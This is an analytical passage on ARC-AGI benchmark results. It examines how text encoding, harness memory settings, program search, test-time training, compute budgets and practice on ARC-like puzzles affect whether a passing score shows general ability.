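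The reply is sound if the question is whether a failing model is an AGI, because a system that cannot keep track of columns lacks an ability that people have. It is less convincing if the question is what the model lacks. Chollet took failure on ARC-AGI-1 to mean a near-total inability to handle unfamiliar situations. But o1-mini solved 39 unfamiliar puzzles and then failed 31 of them when the cells got bigger, so its trouble with those 31 was not an inability to work out a new rule.

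Models have since passed 85% on both static versions while reading the grids as digits, so the text format does not make such scores impossible. These results do not show that the earlier low scores measured reasoning. If anything, they fit the view that some earlier models could reason better than they could read and write large grids.

A pass is easier to interpret than a failure. To produce a correct grid, a model has to read the input, find a rule that works and write out the answer without a slip, and a failure can come from any of these steps. A pass may still depend on the model's familiarity with the notation. GPT-5.2 lost 14 points when symbols replaced the digits. The same loss would take a model that scored 88% down to 74%, well below the 85% threshold.

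### Memory between moves in ARC-AGI-3

Each frame in ARC-AGI-3 is a grid of 64 by 64 cells, so when it is written out as text row by row, vertical neighbours are at least 64 places apart. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that models run out of moves mainly because they misread these frames, and less because they plan poorly. It compared nine ways to present a frame and found large differences in comprehension, with the original text encoding earning only 3 of 28 points. The comparison used the opening frames of just two games, so it offers little support for a claim about the whole benchmark.

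A game also requires memory, because the player learns the rules over many moves. How much a model remembers depends on its harness, the software that passes it each frame, stores its notes and sends back its moves. In July 2026 OpenAI argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* that the official harness made its GPT-5.6 Sol model look worse than it was, because it discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time.

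The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so if each move adds one full frame, the history can hold at most about 42 moves. OpenAI changed both settings by keeping the private reasoning and replacing deletion with compaction, in which the model summarises a long history and continues from the summary. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells the software it recommends, but the change gave the model no information about the games. Sol remained below the 48% that OpenAI estimated for the average human tester, so poor memory did not account for all of its difficulty.

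The two scores that ARC Prize reported for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%, came from different harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward any notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and uses compaction. Astra's scores on the semi-private games depended heavily on the harness at every reasoning-effort setting.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
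|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the Standard harness, more reasoning generally helped. With the Provider Adapter it made almost no difference, presumably because Astra no longer had to reconstruct its understanding of the game at each move. But in the first row, the Provider Adapter added more than 60 points even though Astra was set to do no private reasoning and should have had little of it to preserve. Much of the gain may therefore come from better handling of the long history rather than from preserved reasoning.

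These results also count against the idea that misreading frames is the main limit on the strongest models. ARC Prize describes changes to Astra's memory, not to its perception of the games, and those changes were enough to bring it close to a perfect score. Misreading may still be the main problem for weaker models.

ARC Prize defends the Standard harness by arguing that it gives every company's model the same simple interface and all the information needed to solve each game. It thinks a future AGI should be able to succeed under those conditions. This defense has some merit, since a person with severe memory loss could still learn a game by keeping good notes, and Astra's notes were evidently not good enough. Outsiders can also inspect the notes, unlike the hidden reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserves.

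The Provider Adapter comes closer to the conditions under which people played. The human testers had no scratch pad, but they could remember their thinking from one move to the next. The adapter also matches the way OpenAI trains and deploys its models, and it preserves only a record of the game and the model's own work. It is therefore the fairer test for a comparison with human learning. The Standard harness is better for comparing how well different companies' models perform with the same limited memory.

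GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, scored 70.3% with the Standard harness and 100% with the adapted one. It may keep slightly more useful notes than its predecessor, but it still lost about 30 points when it had to rely on them. If ARC-AGI-3 had an 85% threshold, both Astra models would pass or fail depending on the harness.

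## Whether search and test-time training pass ARC without general ability

A system that reads the grids correctly may still get its score from a method that works on ARC and few other problems. Most of this suspicion concerns program search and test-time training. Program search generates many candidate programs and keeps those that reproduce the demonstration pairs. Test-time training updates a model's weights on the demonstration pairs of the task it is about to answer. If either method can pass the 85% threshold without general ability, passing is weak evidence that a system has that ability.

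### Program search

The designer of a program search first writes a set of basic operations, such as rotating a grid, selecting its largest object or changing an object's colour. The computer chains these operations into programs and runs each program on the demonstration inputs. It discards any program that gets even one cell wrong, applies the remaining programs to the test input and submits up to two of the resulting grids.

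ARC suits search because the demonstration pairs include the correct outputs. The computer can check every candidate against them before submitting an answer, and a wrong guess uses only a little computing time.

Search is difficult because the number of candidate programs grows rapidly with their length. With 100 operations, there are a million (100³) three-step programs and a trillion (100⁶) six-step programs. A computer that tested a million programs per second would finish the three-step programs in one second but need more than 11 days for the six-step ones. The 2026 competition allowed twelve hours for 240 hidden tasks, or three minutes per task (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026, *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*). In three minutes, the same computer could test every four-step program but less than 2% of the five-step ones.

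A bigger search also finds more programs that fit the demonstrations by accident. If one wrong program in a billion fits them all, a trillion candidates will include about a thousand such programs. The search then needs a rule for choosing among the programs that fit, such as preferring the shortest.

The best entries in the 2020 contest were largely searches of this kind, according to *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, and the winner solved about a fifth of the private tasks. Chollet wrote in ARC Prize's o3 post that "basic brute enumeration" could reach up to 50% years before o3, a figure that presumably pools many entries. The method does less well on ARC-AGI-2. Case and Danger's search, guided by hand-written pattern detectors with no neural network, solved 13.33% of the public evaluation tasks using about 30 seconds of processor time per task.

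Guidance that narrowed the 100 operations to five plausible ones at each step would leave only 5⁶, or 15,625, six-step programs to test. A language model can provide this kind of guidance. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write many Python programs for each task and kept those that reproduced the demonstrations. His post *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* reports a score of 50%. According to ARC Prize, GPT-4o scored about 5% when answering directly, though perhaps on different tasks. The search clearly mattered, but so did the model, because random Python programs would almost never fit the demonstrations.

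The programs can also be instructions in English. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) lists a later system by Jeremy Berman that searched over such instructions and reached 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2. A computer cannot run English instructions directly, so a model has to carry them out and may make mistakes.

### Test-time training

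Suppose a task has three demonstration pairs, A, B and C. The system hides the output of C and treats A and B as the demonstrations, which gives it a practice puzzle with a known answer. Hiding the outputs of A and B in turn gives two more. Rotations and reflections produce eight versions of each puzzle, including the original, for a total of 24. Every grid in a puzzle must be rotated or reflected in the same way so that the puzzle still follows a consistent rule. For example, if coloured cells fall to the bottom in the original, they slide to one side in a version turned by 90 degrees.

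The system then adjusts the model's weights to make the correct answers to the practice puzzles more likely. The model then answers the real test input in several orientations, and the system returns the answers to the original orientation and takes a vote. In *LoopSight* (2026), for example, two separately trained copies of a model each answer ten versions of the test input. The system submits the two complete grids with the most votes as its two permitted attempts.

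Akyürek and colleagues showed in 2024 that test-time training improves accuracy on ARC. The ARChitects, who won that year's competition, combined it with search. Their language model trained on each task's demonstrations, generated many possible grids, and ranked them by the probability it assigned them in several orientations.

Chollet designed ARC to require learning a new rule from three examples, so it would be odd to disqualify a system for doing that, and people also practise. But the only information the 24 practice puzzles add to the original three pairs is the designer's assumption that a rotated puzzle is still a sensible puzzle. That assumption holds for ARC but not for many other domains, such as language, where a sentence written backwards is usually not a sentence. Some of the knowledge that makes test-time training work on ARC therefore comes from the designer rather than the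 system.

### How o3 reached 87.5%

OpenAI's o3 was the first system to pass 85% on ARC-AGI-1, and it used far more computing power than any competition entry could. ARC Prize tested it on the 100 semi-private tasks at two settings. It scored 75.7% with six samples, or separate attempts at a solution, per task and 87.5% with 1,024. Both settings used about 56,000 tokens per sample, so the 12-point gain came from taking about 170 times as many samples, not from making each one longer. OpenAI did not explain how the system chose its final answers from these attempts.

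Published estimates of the cost differ by a factor of ten because they apply different prices to the same number of tokens.

| Basis of the estimate | Price per million tokens | Cost per task, 6 samples | Cost per task, 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate, December 2024 | about $60 | $20 | $3,460 |
| Price of o1-pro, March 2025 | about $600 | about $200 | about $34,000 |
| Price of o3-pro, December 2025 | $80 | $26 | $4,560 |

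The first row uses ARC Prize's original figures, as quoted by Pfister and Jud (2025) in *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence*, and the last uses ARC Prize's current table. The middle row is a reconstruction. One line for the public tasks in the current table still implies about $600 per million tokens and seems to be left over from the March estimate. All three rows use retail prices, so none shows what OpenAI spent. Even the lowest estimate for the score above 85% is hundreds of times the roughly $5 per task that ARC Prize says it paid people.

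OpenAI had also trained this version of o3 on 75% of the public training set, or about 300 tasks. ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training, so it could not say how much the training contributed.

The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 did much worse. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), it scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1 at the low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. At medium it returned answers for 93 of the 100 tasks, but it would have reached only 60% even if the missing seven had all been right. OpenAI said that it had not trained the released model directly on ARC. That may not explain the whole drop, because the released version was also a different model, tuned for chat and given less computing power.

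The released o3 scored 1.9% and 2.9% on ARC-AGI-2. Chollet had predicted that the December version might score below 30% even with a lot of computing power. ARC Prize later estimated, from partial testing, that the December version scored about 4% at the lower of its two computing settings. A system that had mastered unfamiliar grid puzzles in general should not have scored so much lower when the rules became more complicated.

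### A competition system from 2026

Frieder's entry, which scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 in the live standings, shows how program search had developed by then. Several copies of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open language model, work on a task independently, each writing and testing programs in its own workspace. A refiner stage then inspects their solutions and revises the proposed grids.

Much of the work went into fitting a large model onto four modest graphics processors. Frieder removed some components and stored many of the remaining weights with only three bits each, then trained the compressed model to imitate the original. A small auxiliary model, trained on records of earlier runs, sped up the model's output by guessing the next tokens. One of the submissions also used weights that Frieder had improved by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. Frieder credits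 the result to the combination of many such choices.

Nguyen and Trinh entered the same competition with the same base model and reached only 56.67% on the semi-private tasks. The 30-point gap comes from how the two teams changed the model and what they built around it. A score near the threshold can therefore depend as much on engineering as on the choice of model.

That engineering does not have to be specific to ARC puzzles. With a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, Nguyen and Trinh raised their score from 26.81% to 44.03%, mostly by managing the model's limited time better and having it check its answers with programs. ARC Prize had measured the same model at about 42% without the time limit. The improvements mainly let the model do under competition conditions what it could already do with enough time.

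### Are ARC tasks too easy to search?

Pfister and Jud of Lab42, a Swiss institute that hosted earlier ARC contests, argue that two features of ARC's format make it a poor test of intelligence. First, every rule combines operations from a small, finite set, so a solver only has to find the right combination and never has to work out how to represent the problem. Second, the solver can use the demonstration pairs to test as many combinations as its computing power allows. Most real problems don't allow this kind of trial and error. Pressing the wrong buttons on a coffee machine spoils the drink, and a driver cannot try a thousand ways of taking a corner. They conclude that o3 succeeded by "massive trialling of predefined operations" and that this cannot be a basis for AGI.

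Their description of the format is largely right, but a problem built from a finite set of operations can still be hard. Every computer program combines a finite set of instructions. The difficulty depends on how long the combinations are and how many of them a solver has to try.

By that measure, the description of o3 looks exaggerated. Suppose o3 needed at least 100 tokens to write out and check one possible rule, which is a low estimate because a single 10-by-10 grid already contains 100 digits. A sample of 56,000 tokens could then cover at most 560 rules, and six samples about 3,400. A blind search through three-step programs would have to consider up to a million. Yet o3 scored 75.7% with six samples, well above what brute enumeration had achieved, so it must have been guessing well, whether or not that counts as general ability. The 1,024-sample run could have covered more than half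 a million rules, so "massive" fairly describes that run.

The ARChitects' 2024 system did well on the first version of ARC-AGI but fell to 3% on ARC-AGI-2, about the same as the released o3. Yet the rules in ARC-AGI-2 also draw on core knowledge, and its demonstration pairs also let a solver easily check every candidate rule. This suggests that these features are not enough to make the puzzles easy.

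Later systems needed fewer attempts to solve harder puzzles. *Think Through a Bottleneck* (2026) reports 87.8% on ARC-AGI-2, at $3.98 per task, for a method that runs Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro repeatedly until independent runs agree. The method relaxes its standard of agreement if 25 runs don't produce a consensus. So about 25 runs were usually enough for a score that had taken o3 1,024 samples on the easier ARC-AGI-1.

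People also solve these puzzles by trying ideas and checking them against the examples, but a person can check only a few in the two or three minutes they spend on a task. People and machines therefore differ partly in how many ideas they check. This difference still matters under Chollet's efficiency-based definition of intelligence.

Pfister and Jud's point about free trials is somewhat less convincing now that ARC-AGI-3 has appeared, because each extra action in its games can lower the score and there are no demonstration pairs to check a theory against. Frieder's system, using the same base model, scored 75.56% in the live standings by testing its theories in short sequences of moves and recording which ones it had ruled out. GPT-6 Astra scored higher. Neither result shows that these systems could cope where a single mistake is disastrous, because a wrong move in these games only lowers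 the score.

### Practice on ARC-like puzzles

Although hidden test tasks stop a system from memorising the answers, it can still practise the same kind of puzzle. Pfister and Jud point out that the competition limits computing power during the test but not during the training beforehand. A developer can therefore train a model on millions of artificial ARC puzzles first.

General-purpose models have probably also had exposure to ARC tasks in training. ARC Prize thought that even the released o3 had some indirect exposure, because the public tasks are widely available online. ARC Prize (2025) later reported that models matched digits to the correct ARC colours in their reasoning, although the prompt had not mentioned colours. GPT-5.2's score fell when Beger and colleagues replaced the digits with other symbols, which also suggests familiarity with the benchmark.

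Knowing the colour code is not enough to solve a new puzzle, however, and Nguyen and Trinh give some evidence of how much practice helps. They started with a small model from the 2025 winners, already trained on many synthetic puzzles. Training it further on 1,920 real ARC tasks raised its average score on the hidden tasks from 28.96% to 31.72%. They also generated 95,993 new puzzles, rejecting any that simple shortcuts could solve, but no version trained on synthetic tasks did better than the one trained on real tasks alone. Single runs of the same system varied by about two points, so small effects would be hard to see.

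These experiments measure how much additional practice helps a model that has already had a lot, so they do not show how well it would have done without any practice. They suggest that more practice puzzles of this kind would not have brought that model close to 85%, though a larger model might benefit more from them.

### Small systems that only do ARC

The clearest evidence that ARC scores can reflect narrow skill comes from small models that do nothing but solve ARC puzzles. The Tiny Recursive Model, which won ARC Prize's top paper award in 2025, has about 7 million parameters and scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. CompressARC, which trains on one puzzle at a time with no earlier training, scored between 20% and 34% on ARC-AGI-1. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small model trained from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card. Vakde chose ARC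 partly because every concept in the evaluation tasks also occurs in the training tasks, which supports Pfister and Jud's view that the puzzles recombine familiar pieces.

Few people would call these models generally intelligent, but they score about as high on the first version of ARC-AGI as much broader systems do. The following four all scored between 53% and 54%.

| System | Type | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
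|---|---|---|---|
| The ARChitects' 2024 entry | Language model retrained to output ARC grids | 53.5% | 3% |
| o3, medium setting | General-purpose model | 53% | 2.9% |
| URM | Small recursive network | 53.8% | 16.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | General-purpose model | 53.5% | 10.3% |

The comparison is rough because the systems did not all face the same test set, and the URM figures, from *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026), allow only one attempt per test input. But a score of 53% does not show whether a system can also write a letter or correct a computer program, as two of these can, or only produce grids, like the other two.

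A correct grid does not prove that a system found the intended rule. In the falling-cells puzzle described earlier, the stacking rule and the deleting rule would both give the right answer if no two coloured cells in the test grid shared a column. Beger and colleagues therefore asked models for their rules as well as the grids. A stated rule is useful evidence, though it may not accurately describe how the model reached its answer.

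The small systems have not passed 85%, which limits what critics can infer from them. Their results show that narrow skill is enough to solve about half of ARC-AGI-1. On ARC-AGI-2, the best score for a small model has risen over the past year. Faisal reports 35.69% in the live standings for a 76-million-parameter model trained from scratch. Another such increase would make it harder to argue that passing requires more than narrow skill.

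### Specialised solvers and general models

A pass by a specialised solver is mainly evidence about ARC. The solver's designers chose its operations, practice puzzles and method of combining answers with ARC tasks in mind, and it may be useless for anything else. Frieder's system is a mixed case because its search procedure targets ARC, but its language model was not built for that purpose.

General-purpose models now pass without a specialised solver. In ARC Prize's results, Qwen3.8-27B scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1, the same as o3 had scored with 1,024 samples. It cost $0.45 per task even on the harder second version, so enormous computing power cannot explain its pass. ARC puzzles in its training data may have helped, as they may have for any recent model.

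A pass by a general model is better evidence of wider ability if its developer did not train it specifically for the test. Outsiders usually cannot verify this, so the best check is to give the model a different kind of unfamiliar problem. Qwen3.8-27B scored only 42.4% on ARC-AGI-2, which uses the same format as ARC-AGI-1. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 97.5% and 92.5% on the static puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, but 7.78% on the games of ARC-AGI-3. The harness explains only part of the low ARC-AGI-3 score, so most of GPT-5.6's skill with static puzzles did not carry over to learning a game.
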